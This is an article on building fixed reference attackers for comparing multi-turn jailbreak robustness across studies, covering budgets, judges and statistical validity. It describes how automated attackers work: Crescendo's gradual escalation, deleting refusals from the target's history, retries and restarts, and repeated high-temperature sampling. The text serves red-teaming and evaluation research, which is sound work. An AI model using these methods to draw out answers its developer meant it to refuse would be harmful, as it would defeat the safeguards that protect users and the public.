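# Reference attackers for comparing multi-turn jailbreak robustness across studies

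## What an automated multi-turn attacker is and which settings define it

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a language model to give an answer that its developer meant it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes it as a direct prompting attack, which the system's own user carries out by sending messages and reading the replies. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user spreads the attempt over a conversation. Researchers now automate this with a program, usually built around a second language model, that holds the conversation and tries to draw out the forbidden answer.

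The attacker model is the language model that writes the messages. The target is the model or system that receives them, including any filters around it. Researchers give the attacker a list of harmful requests, called the behaviour set, and report an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of those requests for which a judge decided that the attack succeeded within its budget. The ASR depends on the attacker as well as the target, though papers often present it as a measure of the target's robustness. An attacker with a larger budget and a more lenient judge will get a higher ASR against the same target.

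An attacker's configuration is everything that determines how it behaves: its model, instructions, strategies, code, sampling settings (which control how random its wording is), budget and stopping rule. A reference attacker is a configuration that research teams fix, give a version number and reuse to compare results across studies.

Several groups rely on these rates. Developers attack their own models before release to find and fix weaknesses, a practice called red teaming (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024, *HarmBench*). Academic groups use the rates to rank attacks and defences. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a shared benchmark for this purpose, reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 team was an early user. Auditors and regulators also have an interest in the rates. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, cites the EU AI Act and NIST's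 guidance as reasons for wanting safety results that outsiders can interpret. It also reports that organisations differ in their protocols, attempt budgets and judges, which makes models hard to compare.

### Why a conversation gives an attacker more room

A harmful request is easiest to recognise when one message contains all of it, but in a conversation the attacker can spread it over several. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how the attacker usually begins by establishing an innocent context and drawing cooperative answers. By the time the attacker sharpens the request, the target may have accepted part of the framing or written material that leads up to the harmful answer. Each message need not look dangerous by itself. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, concludes that a detector must read the whole dialogue,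 because a score for one prompt misses an intention split across several.

In symbols, a target $M$ that receives a single prompt $q$ returns a reply $r = M(q)$. In a conversation, the reply at turn $t$ is

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $H_{t-1}$ is the history of all earlier messages and replies. The attacker writes $q_t$ and has also shaped $H_{t-1}$, part of which is text in the target's own words.

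*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared expert red-teamers, working through a chat window, with six automated attacks on four defences. According to the paper's abstract, the humans succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench's requests against defences that had reported single-digit rates for automated single-turn attacks. That comparison adds turns and also replaces a program with a skilled person. The researchers published their 537 successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, or a little over five each.

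*MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of multiple turns. It compares multi-turn conversations with single-turn prompts that the program ADV-LLM generated for the same group of harmful intents. At six turns, the success rate rose by up to 44.8%, but this is a best case because it comes from the five categories of request in which the single-turn prompts did worst.

The attacker can also respond to a refusal by rewording the question, or abandon the conversation and start another. A high multi-turn ASR therefore reflects both accumulated context and repeated attempts, and the rate alone does not show how much each contributed.

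Repeated attempts do not by themselves make an attack multi-turn, though the literature is inconsistent on this. PAIR, a 2023 attack, uses an attacker model to revise a prompt based on the target's replies and needs about twenty queries. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* classifies it as multi-turn, while *X-Teaming* (2025), which presents its own multi-turn attack, lists it as a single-turn baseline. The single-turn label fits better because PAIR sends each revised prompt as the opening message of a new conversation, so the target never receives any conversation history.

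### The attack loop

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five published multi-turn attacks from the same five parts: an attack strategy, prompt generation, an evaluation function, flow control and prompt refinement. Researchers can swap one part without changing the others. These parts also describe what any automated multi-turn attacker does.

The attacker starts with one harmful request and a strategy, which is a general plan for the conversation, such as a persona or an order of topics. Some attackers use one fixed strategy for every request, while others have the attacker model write new strategies for each one.

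Prompt generation turns the strategy into a message to send to the target. The attacker can draft all its messages before the conversation begins (offline) or write each one based on the replies so far (online). If the target has safeguards, one filter may block or alter the message before it reaches the model, and another may rewrite the reply or replace it with a refusal. The attacker receives only the final text.

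The evaluation function, or judge, scores that reply against the harmful request. Depending on the attack, the score may be a yes or no, a refusal flag, a measure of similarity or a grade from 1 to 5. The in-loop judge guides the attacker during the conversation, and the outcome judge determines whether the attack counts as a success in the published rate. One model with one set of instructions can do both jobs, but researchers can also use a different judge for each, so "the judge" in a paper may refer to either.

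Flow control then picks the next action: advance to a new turn, retry the current one, return to an earlier turn, restart from the beginning, or stop. If it orders a retry, prompt refinement rewrites the message that failed while keeping its purpose. Each pass through the loop thus has four steps, which Zhang and colleagues write as

$$q_t \sim G(\pi, x, H_{t-1}, e_{<t}), \quad r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \quad e_t = E(r_t, x), \quad a_t = C(H_t, e_t).$$

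Here $x$ is the harmful request, $\pi$ is the strategy and $G$ is the prompt generator. The judge $E$ gives the score $e_t$, and $e_{<t}$ are its earlier scores. The flow controller $C$ picks the action $a_t$. The $\sim$ means the generator samples its message, so two runs with identical settings can produce different conversations.

The five attacks in MT-JailBench fill these slots differently. Crescendo moves gradually from harmless questions towards the harmful one. Chain of Attack sends a series of messages that come closer in meaning to the harmful request. Foot-In-The-Door builds on small acts of compliance. ActorBreaker approaches the request through people or things connected with it. X-Teaming divides planning, execution and revision among several model-driven agents. The table gives their settings as Zhang and colleagues implemented them.

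| Attack | Strategy | Messages | Judge | Refinement after a failed message | Flow control follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Fixed | Online | 5-point | Uses the target's reply | Refusals |
| Chain of Attack | Fixed | Offline | Yes/no | Uses the target's reply | Similarity to the request |
| Foot-In-The-Door | Fixed | Offline | Yes/no | Adds an intermediate step | Refusals |
| ActorBreaker | New for each request | Offline | 5-point | Uses the target's reply | Refusals |
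| X-Teaming | New for each request | Online | 5-point | Uses written criticism from a model | Judge's score |

Any two rows differ in at least two columns, so if one of these attacks scores higher than another in their original forms, the difference could come from the messages, the judge, the controller or a combination of these.

### Turns, retries, restarts and target calls

Papers state an attacker's budget in several units, which can diverge widely. For example, suppose a bookshop's chatbot has instructions never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. An attacker tries to get the murderer's name and may use up to five turns per conversation.

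The attacker asks where the novel is set, then which characters had quarrelled with the victim, and the chatbot answers each question. When the attacker asks whom the police arrest in the last chapter, the chatbot declines. The controller orders a retry, so the program deletes the question and the refusal from the history and asks what the last chapter is about. The chatbot declines again. The program deletes that exchange too, and the attacker asks who appears in the epilogue. The chatbot gives a partial answer, which stays in the history. The conversation now contains three turns, although the chatbot has generated five replies.

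Two more questions get useless answers and use up the remaining turns. The controller then restarts by opening a new conversation with an empty history and the same goal. The chatbot names the murderer on the second turn of this conversation.

A turn is one message and its reply, kept in the history. A retry is another attempt at the same turn after the program has removed an unsatisfactory reply. A restart is a new conversation for the same request. A target call is any reply the target generates, whether or not it stays in the history. The attack on the bookshop took seven turns across two conversations, two retries, one restart and nine target calls. A paper could truthfully call it an attack with a five-turn limit, and a reader who saw only the final transcript would think it needed two messages.

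Removing failed exchanges changes what the target reads as well as how much of its budget the attacker uses. In the bookshop example, the chatbot's two refusals were no longer in the conversation when it answered the question about the epilogue. *AJAR* (2026), which describes a framework for running multi-turn attacks on AI agents, attributes part of its improvement over earlier implementations to controlling what evidence stays visible to the target.

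Zhang and colleagues set separate limits on turns and "interactions". An interaction consists of writing a message, sending it to the target, scoring the reply and choosing the next action. It corresponds closely to a target call, with some exceptions. For example, the original Foot-In-The-Door also queries the target while preparing messages, outside the framework's loop. Zhang and colleagues removed this step from their component experiments for fairness. Drafts that the attacker discards without sending use no target calls.

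### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Some authors call an attacker adaptive when it reacts to the target's latest reply. *X-Teaming* uses the word this way in its subtitle, for agents that adjust their plan during the conversation. "Live" is a better term for an attacker that writes each message in response to the target's earlier replies. The opposite is a fixed script, such as a stored human conversation that researchers replay against a new model, even though its later messages respond to what a different model wrote. Attacks that plan offline fall in between, since they follow a prepared series of messages but rewrite one when it fails.

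In the literature on defences, "adaptive" has another meaning. Chao and colleagues call an attack adaptive when researchers have tailored it to the defence under test. They argue that a proper evaluation of a defence needs such attacks, because prompts that worked on an undefended model give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. This kind of adaptation happens before the conversation, when someone studies the target and redesigns or tunes the attacker against it.

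An attacker can be live without being adaptive, and vice versa. Crescendo run with the same settings on twenty targets is live in every conversation but adaptive to none of the targets. If a team studies one company's filter and writes a single fixed script to get past it, that script is adaptive but not live. A reference attacker can be live, but it cannot be adaptive and also stay the same from study to study. Researchers disagree about how serious this limitation is.

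### The common set-up of MT-JailBench

MT-JailBench (May 2026) keeps most of the setup around the attacker constant, so its experiments are unusually informative about the settings they vary. In all of them, Qwen-2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, writes and refines the messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o is the judge. The harmful requests are a subset of 159 from HarmBench that earlier multi-turn work also used, so each success changes the ASR by about 0.6 percentage points.

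Zhang and colleagues limited every conversation to five turns. For the main comparison, they ran each attack under two budgets. The larger budget followed the attack's original publication and allowed up to 50 interactions. The smaller one allowed ten, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Later experiments, which swapped parts between attacks, allowed 20. The researchers judged the results using three sets of instructions adapted from the original attacks, two that produce a yes or no and one that produces a grade from 1 to 5. Both the budget and the judge changed the ranking of the attacks.

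The four main targets were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B. A wider test covered 21 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several from the Llama 4, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families. All of them predate the frontier models of October 2026, so the percentages describe older systems. The evidence on how much the attacker's settings change the attack success rate against the same target still applies to newer ones.

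The experiments use Qwen-2.5-32B as the only attacker, so they cannot show how much the choice of attacker model matters. Another limitation is that GPT-4o grades its own replies when it is also the target. Zhang and colleagues warn that rates for the commercial models may reflect the provider's filters as well as the model itself. They offer the framework as a tool for controlled comparison, not as an absolute measure of safety.

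### What HarmBench and JailbreakBench standardised

Benchmark builders had taken up comparability two years earlier, for simpler attacks. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated red teaming. They also found that the number of tokens (word fragments) the target generates, which nobody had standardised, could change the ASR by up to 30% under the text-matching judges of the time.

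HarmBench fixed that number at 512. It also had targets always choose the most probable next token, so that the same prompt should give the same reply. It supplied 510 harmful behaviours, 100 for development and 410 for testing, and forbade researchers to tune attacks or defences on the test set. It provided a version of Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned for the task, as the judge. A reply counts as a success if the target clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if it does so badly, because the aim is to measure the target's safeguards and not its competence.

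The benchmark's procedure has three steps. An attack method turns each behaviour $y$ into test cases $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the target $f$ completes each one with $T$ tokens, and a classifier $c$ marks each completion as 1 or 0. The success rate is the average:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i), y).$$

Each HarmBench test case is a prompt that receives one completion. HarmBench's formula includes neither a conversation history nor the number of times the method queried the target while composing its test cases. It averages over attempts, whereas MT-JailBench counts a request as a success if the attack obtains one satisfactory reply within the budget. An attacker that succeeds on one try in ten would score 10% under HarmBench's formula, but about 65% under MT-JailBench's if it had ten independent tries per request.

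JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, fixes a different selection of settings. It has 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic to test whether a model refuses too much. It prescribes what an attacker may do, the system prompts, the format in which messages reach the model, and the judge. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B as the judge after testing six candidates on 300 labelled examples. JailbreakBench also stores successful prompts and maintains a public leaderboard. Its default reply length is 150 tokens, against 512 in HarmBench, so two teams could each follow a published standard and still differ on a setting already known to matter.

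JailbreakBench defines a jailbreak as a single input prompt that makes the target produce the harmful text, and its archive stores one prompt and one response for each behaviour. Chao and colleagues deliberately did not standardise attack implementations in the benchmark because they expected researchers to adapt attacks to each defence. HarmBench included 18 red-teaming methods, but all are single-turn. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) credits HarmBench with a clear threat model, a taxonomy of behaviours and a reproducible scoring pipeline, but not with a configuration for a multi-turn attacker.

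Researchers who develop multi-turn attacks reuse HarmBench's requests but supply the rest of the setup themselves. The number of requests also varies, with *AJAR* reporting results on 200 and MT-JailBench on 159. According to *X-Teaming*, Chain of Attack had an open implementation in 2025, but only part of the code for RACE, another multi-turn attack, had been released, and none of Crescendo's. Anyone who wanted Crescendo as a baseline had to rebuild it from the published description, and the rebuilt versions perform differently. On 200 HarmBench behaviours, the version in *AJAR* reproduced the attack more effectively than the one in PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit.

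## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

Any two published success rates come from studies that differ in several settings, and the purpose of the comparison determines which differences matter. A company choosing between two models needs a different experiment from a team testing a filter or ranking attacks.

### Three kinds of comparison

The first kind of comparison runs one attacker against several targets. Zhang and colleagues did this with CrescendoX, which combines Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. They ran it on all 21 targets with the same budget and judge.

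The result of such a test applies to the attacker used, because a different attacker can change the order of the targets. In MT-JailBench's strictest comparison, which allowed ten interactions and required three judges to agree, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests against GPT-4o and 45.9% against Llama-3-8B. Foot-In-The-Door succeeded on 17.6% and 22.6%, respectively, so Llama-3-8B looked less robust, but by only eight requests out of 159. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports a larger reversal between two small open-weight models. The best PAIR configuration reached 75% on Qwen3-0.6B and 69% on Mistral-7B. Bijection learning, which teaches the target a cipher and then sends the request in it, reached 52% and 81% at its best. Some orderings stay the same when the attacker changes. GPT-5 had the lowest attack success rate of the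 four main targets in MT-JailBench under all five attacks.

A comparison of defences keeps the target model and changes the safeguard around it. It needs a run with no safeguard as a baseline, and harmless requests as well, because a filter that blocks every message would have an ASR of zero. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that screen incoming prompts, uses a single judge model throughout, and three people checked a subset of the judge's labels. For defences that monitor conversations, it reports both false positives and the share of real jailbreaks detected. A fixed attacker does not adapt to the defence, so an attacker tuned against that defence may do much better.

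To compare attackers, researchers keep the target fixed and change the attacking program. The reference attacker is the baseline that a new attack has to beat. The result holds only for that target. In the same strict comparison, Crescendo had the highest rate on three of the four targets, but X-Teaming led on GPT-5 by 25.2% to 18.3%.

| Setting | Comparing targets | Comparing defences | Comparing attackers |
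|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Varies | Fixed | Fixed |
| Safeguards | Vary with the target | Vary, including none | Fixed |
| Attacker's model, instructions, strategies and code | Fixed | Fixed, with tuned attackers reported separately | Vary |
| Attacker's budget | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Behaviour set | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Outcome judge | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Extra check | Judge's errors on each target | Harmless requests refused | Plain requests with the same number of tries |

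### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two success rates can support a claim that one system is safer or one attack is stronger. They begin with the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial, but calling the new treatment better is a claim about future patients, which uses the percentages as estimates of survival in that wider population. If the researchers had measured survival after two years in one group and three in the other, a larger sample would not have made the comparison valid.

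A success rate is also an estimate, and Chouldechova and colleagues define the quantity it estimates using three components. The success criteria $s$ determine which replies count as harmful, the goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of harmful requests the claim covers, and the conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. In the earlier bookshop chatbot example, $s$ would determine whether a strong hint about the murderer counts as giving away the ending, $\mathcal{D}$ would be the range of novels customers might ask about, and $\mathcal{C}$ would include the limit of five turns per conversation.

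For an attacker with one try per request, the quantity is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,s(r, x) = 1\,],$$

the probability that a request $x$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ leads to a reply $r$ that meets the criteria under conditions $\mathcal{C}$. If the attacker has $K$ tries and needs only one success, the quantity becomes

$$\alpha_K = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,s(r_k, x) = 1 \text{ for at least one } k \le K\,].$$

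Researchers cannot observe either quantity directly. They use a finite list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a judge in place of $s$.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing $\alpha$ for one attack with $\alpha_{50}$ for another fails this condition, just as comparing two-year with three-year survival does. The second, measurement validity, requires that each published rate accurately estimates its quantity. Unsuitable requests or a judge with uneven errors can violate the second condition even when the first holds. Confidence intervals don't show whether either condition is met, because they describe only random variation from sampling.

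The paper formally defines and tests attacks that alter a single prompt. Its argument extends easily to conversations, where the conditions also include turns, retries and restarts, so two studies have more ways to estimate different quantities under the same name.

### The repeated-sampling experiment

The paper's main example is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation, their own method, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the target's sampling settings. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

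Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one reply per request. If each reply had a 1% chance of succeeding, 392 independent replies would include at least one success about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, using the prompts it builds during its search.

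They then reran the experiment with 100 requests and drew 49 replies under every setting to separate the effect of the settings from that of extra tries. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is), but the rate for at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one reply, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. The average barely changed, but 49 tries turned many of the small chances into successes. The pattern was less clear on the 7B chat model, where the single-reply rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

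A second test compared elaborate jailbreaks with repeating the original request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and obtained at least one success on 83% of them. The requests came from Chu and colleagues' study of 17 jailbreak methods. The best of those methods had reached 88% on the same model with around 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

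A temperature of 2.0 is also far above normal use and can produce incoherent text that a judge may mistake for a harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at 0.8, their software's default. With one reply per request, none of their 50 unmodified requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B. With 100 replies per request, 80% succeeded according to the classifier from Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues had also used, but only 50% did according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The 83% is therefore probably too high, but repeating a request still has a large effect under either judge.

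Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing unmodified requests with as many tries as the attack gets. For a multi-turn attacker that can call the target 50 times, that would mean sending the unmodified request in 50 fresh conversations. If the attacker does no better, its conversational strategy has added no measurable benefit.

### One try and ten tries

Even with the same attacker and judge, which of two targets looks safer can depend on the number of tries. Suppose an attacker's first try succeeds 10% of the time, on average, against both Target A and Target B. Every request has a 10% chance of succeeding against Target A, while against Target B half the requests have a 20% chance and the other half have none. The attacker restarts after each failure and learns nothing from it, so the tries are independent.

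A request with chance $p$ on each try succeeds at least once in $N$ tries with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. After ten tries, the expected success rates are

$$\text{Target A: } 1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%, \qquad \text{Target B: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.8^{10}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 \approx 45\%.$$

| Tries per request | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
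| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

The success rate against Target B can never exceed 50%, because the attacker cannot succeed on half the requests. Putting the target's average of 10% into the formula gives 65% after ten tries, which is 20 points too high. Nguyen and colleagues warn against this use of the formula. For a given average, the success rate over several tries is always lower when the chances vary between requests than when they are equal.

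The order of two targets can also reverse with more tries. A third target, against which every request had an 8% chance of success, would look safer than Target B on one try, but its rate after ten would be about 57%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal between two attackers. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a prompt succeeded less often than ADV-LLM with one try each, but more often with 15.

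Feng and colleagues attribute such reversals to how the chance of success varies across requests, which they model with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $N$, their model predicts that the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to $N^{-a}$. When many requests have almost no chance of success, $a$ is small and the success rate climbs slowly. The model gives every request some chance above zero, so it would not reproduce Target B's ceiling.

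A developer worried about casual misuse might care about the one-try rate, while one expecting persistent attackers needs the ten-try rate, so neither is correct in general. Publishing the number of successes and tries for each request would let readers see the difference between Targets A and B.

The formula applies to independent restarts. In a multi-turn attack, a retry shares its history with the failed message before it, and the attacker may use the target's refusal to write a better message. Researchers therefore have to measure how the rate grows with the budget.

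### What a reference attacker can fix

A reference attacker fixes the attacker's side of the conditions $\mathcal{C}$, so if two studies use the same version, their results won't differ because one allowed a single try and the other allowed 392. A live attacker will still send different messages to different targets, but it will choose them by the same procedure.

The reference attacker does not control the target's own settings, such as its system prompt and temperature, so studies need to match or disclose these separately. The Llama 2 experiments show that temperature can change the attack success rate over many tries even when it hardly affects the rate on a single try.

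Teams can also share a reference attacker and still define harm differently. HarmBench counts a clumsy attempt to comply as a success, whereas another team may want to count only useful help. Both definitions are reasonable for different purposes, but they measure different things even when the attacker is the same.

A reference attacker also cannot fix a poor list of requests. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in that category and found that complying with one would clearly violate the OpenAI policy on which the category was based, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several asked only whether the model could do something, so a truthful "yes" might count as a successful attack.

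Finally, testing with a single configuration misses some weaknesses. With three rounds of refinement, the strongest of the three standard PAIR instruction templates succeeded on 69% of requests against Mistral-7B. Maple and colleagues found that at least one of the three succeeded on 88% of requests. Some of that gain may come from having three chances, for the reasons above. Either way, a reference attacker's success rate is an estimate for its own configuration, and the share of requests on which some attacker could succeed is likely to be higher.

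### Whether full standardisation is enough

Chouldechova and colleagues object that even a completely standardised experiment can mislead, because the judge may make more mistakes on one target than on another. If the judge recognises a share $\mathrm{TPR}$ of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share $\mathrm{FPR}$ of the failures, the expected success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

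In their example, two targets both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On the first target, the judge recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. The expected published rates are therefore 46% and 60%, a 14-point gap between equally vulnerable systems tested with the same attacker, requests, budget and judge.

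Such differences occur in practice. The paper cites earlier work in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

The problem grows with the number of replies the judge checks. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that mistakes 1% of failures for successes, independently each time, would report success on 39.5% of requests after 50 replies, even if every reply was harmless. At an error rate of 0.2%, the figure would be 9.5%. A multi-turn attacker that stops at the first apparent success could therefore make one safe target look four times as vulnerable as another.

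Standardisation can even hide a judge's errors. HarmBench fixed the length of replies because length changed the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a harmful answer rarely becomes harmless because more text follows it, so the judge's errors probably varied with length. Fixing the length makes studies agree with one another without correcting those errors.

A fair comparison does not always require repeating a procedure exactly, either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, which requires one definition but different tests in English and French. Similarly, an English-speaking reference attacker might fail against a chatbot that works mainly in French, making the chatbot look more robust than it is.

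The objection is correct, but it does not make a reference attacker pointless. In the example with rates of 46% and 60%, researchers who had kept everything else the same could look for the cause in the judge. If each target had also faced a different attacker with a different budget, they could not tell how much of the gap came from each. Once people have labelled a sample of replies from both targets, the formula can be rearranged to estimate the true rate:

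$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For the two targets, this gives $(0.46-0.16)/0.60$ and $(0.60-0.30)/0.60$, both equal to 50%. This form of the correction works when the judge scores one reply per request. When an attack counts the best of many replies, researchers have to check the judge's errors over the whole process. The human labels are imperfect too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823 for the labels in one of its two datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

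Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for producing comparable rates. Researchers should define what they are measuring, including the criteria, requests and conditions. They should state the exact quantity each rate estimates and check that comparing those quantities would support their claim. They should also check that complying with each request would be harmful. Finally, they should report the judge's errors separately for each target and attack method, with a statistical correction where the errors differ substantially. These steps must happen before or during the experiment, because Chouldechova and colleagues often could not repair a comparison afterwards unless the original team had kept very detailed logs.

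## Choosing and fixing the attacker model

Studies often run the same named attack with different models writing the attacker's messages. For Crescendo, the original paper used GPT-4, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang and colleagues) used Qwen-2.5-32B, and *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. *SEMA* also used GPT-4o-mini for GOAT, another multi-turn attack, whose own paper does not name an attacker model. A reference attacker needs one fixed model, and the choice matters more if the success rate varies widely between models.

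### How much the attacker model changes the success rate

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, drawn from 22 open-weight attackers and 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers first fine-tuned the attackers to remove their refusals, so that differences in willingness to attack would not distort the comparison. They then ran each pair on the first 50 HarmBench requests with four attacks, of which only Crescendo is multi-turn. A request counted as a success if HarmBench's judge accepted a reply from any of up to 25 tries.

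The paper measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. An attacker's success rate, averaged over the targets, rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The results section reports a rank correlation above 0.84 between the two, while the introduction reports one above 0.88. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the attackers in the same order. Attack success tracked scores on the social-science parts of the test more closely than scores on the scientific and technical parts.

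More capable targets were also harder to break, so Panfilov and colleagues modelled success as a function of the gap between the two models. If $c_A$ and $c_T$ are the scores of the attacker and the target, written as fractions, the model is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b, \qquad \delta = \operatorname{logit}(c_A) - \operatorname{logit}(c_T),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The ASR is the highest that any of the four attacks reached for that pair. The median line across targets has $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. It leaves out Llama 2 and Llama-3-8B, which were much harder to break than their scores predicted. The table applies this line to two invented attackers and two invented targets.

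| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | ASR against a target scoring 50% | ASR against a target scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 1% |
| 60% | 48% | 8% |

The attack success rate against the same target is 9% or 48%, depending on the attacker model. The weaker attacker is also little use for measuring the stronger target's robustness, because its 1% success rate there amounts to only one or two of MT-JailBench's 159 requests. Two strong targets that differ in robustness could both show success rates close to zero against this attacker.

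These figures come mostly from single-turn attacks, and each attacker model also served as its own in-loop judge. In a separate test with PAIR, changing the judge hardly affected the success rate over 25 tries, which suggests that the messages mattered more than the scoring. This result may not apply to multi-turn attacks, where the attacker may also use the judge's score to decide whether to retry or move on.

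In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare their attack, R³, with three earlier ones in a multi-turn setting. R³ deletes an unsuccessful exchange from the target's history but keeps a note for the attacker of what failed and why. The researchers ran all four attacks with the February 2024 versions of Mistral Small and Mistral Large. Each run was limited to 20 target calls, and the same judge model scored every run. The table gives the share of tasks from the Crescendo paper's list on which at least one of five runs succeeded.

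| Target | R³, Mistral Small | R³, Mistral Large | Crescendo, Mistral Small | Crescendo, Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.3% | 53.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.3% | 46.7% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 46.7% | 60.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.3% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
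| Average | 40.0% | 57.8% | 27.8% | 25.6% |

The stronger attacker model raised R³'s score by an average of 18 points but lowered Crescendo's by two. On HarmBench requests, Crescendo did worse with Mistral Large against all six targets, falling from 11.1% to 2.2% on GPT-4o mini. The benefit of a stronger model therefore depends on the attack program that uses it. On some targets, R³ with the weaker model beat earlier attacks with the stronger one by as much as 34 points.

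Changing the attacker model also changed the order of the targets. With Mistral Small as the attacker, R³ succeeded most often against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and least often against GPT-4o among the six targets. With Mistral Large, it succeeded least often against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rates move in steps of 6.7 points, which corresponds to 15 tasks, so chance outcomes in a few conversations could account for much of this reversal. On the larger HarmBench set, R³ succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with either attacker.

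Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*. Their single-turn attack, TriageFuzz, uses a second open-weight model, the surrogate, to estimate which words in a prompt are likely to cause a refusal. The attacker model then rewrites those parts. They tested Vicuna-13B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B as attackers on six targets. Success rates typically stayed within three points of each other, and trends across targets were consistent. They also changed the surrogate and reported that the order of the targets held, a stronger claim than they made for the attacker models.

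The three attackers in that test had 8 to 13 billion parameters, a much narrower range than Panfilov and colleagues covered, and the surrogate had already done part of the work. There was also little room for a difference to appear, because TriageFuzz with Vicuna-13B succeeded on 88% to 96% of requests against every target within 25 calls. The result shows that the choice between similar models made little difference to one attack when most of its attempts succeeded. It may not hold for a multi-turn attacker with success rates of 20% or 40%.

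### One open-weight model for every target

The simplest reference attacker uses one model whose weights anyone can download. Researchers can store the weights and run the same model years later, and no provider can filter its messages or withdraw it. Using one model also keeps the attacker's capability constant across targets.

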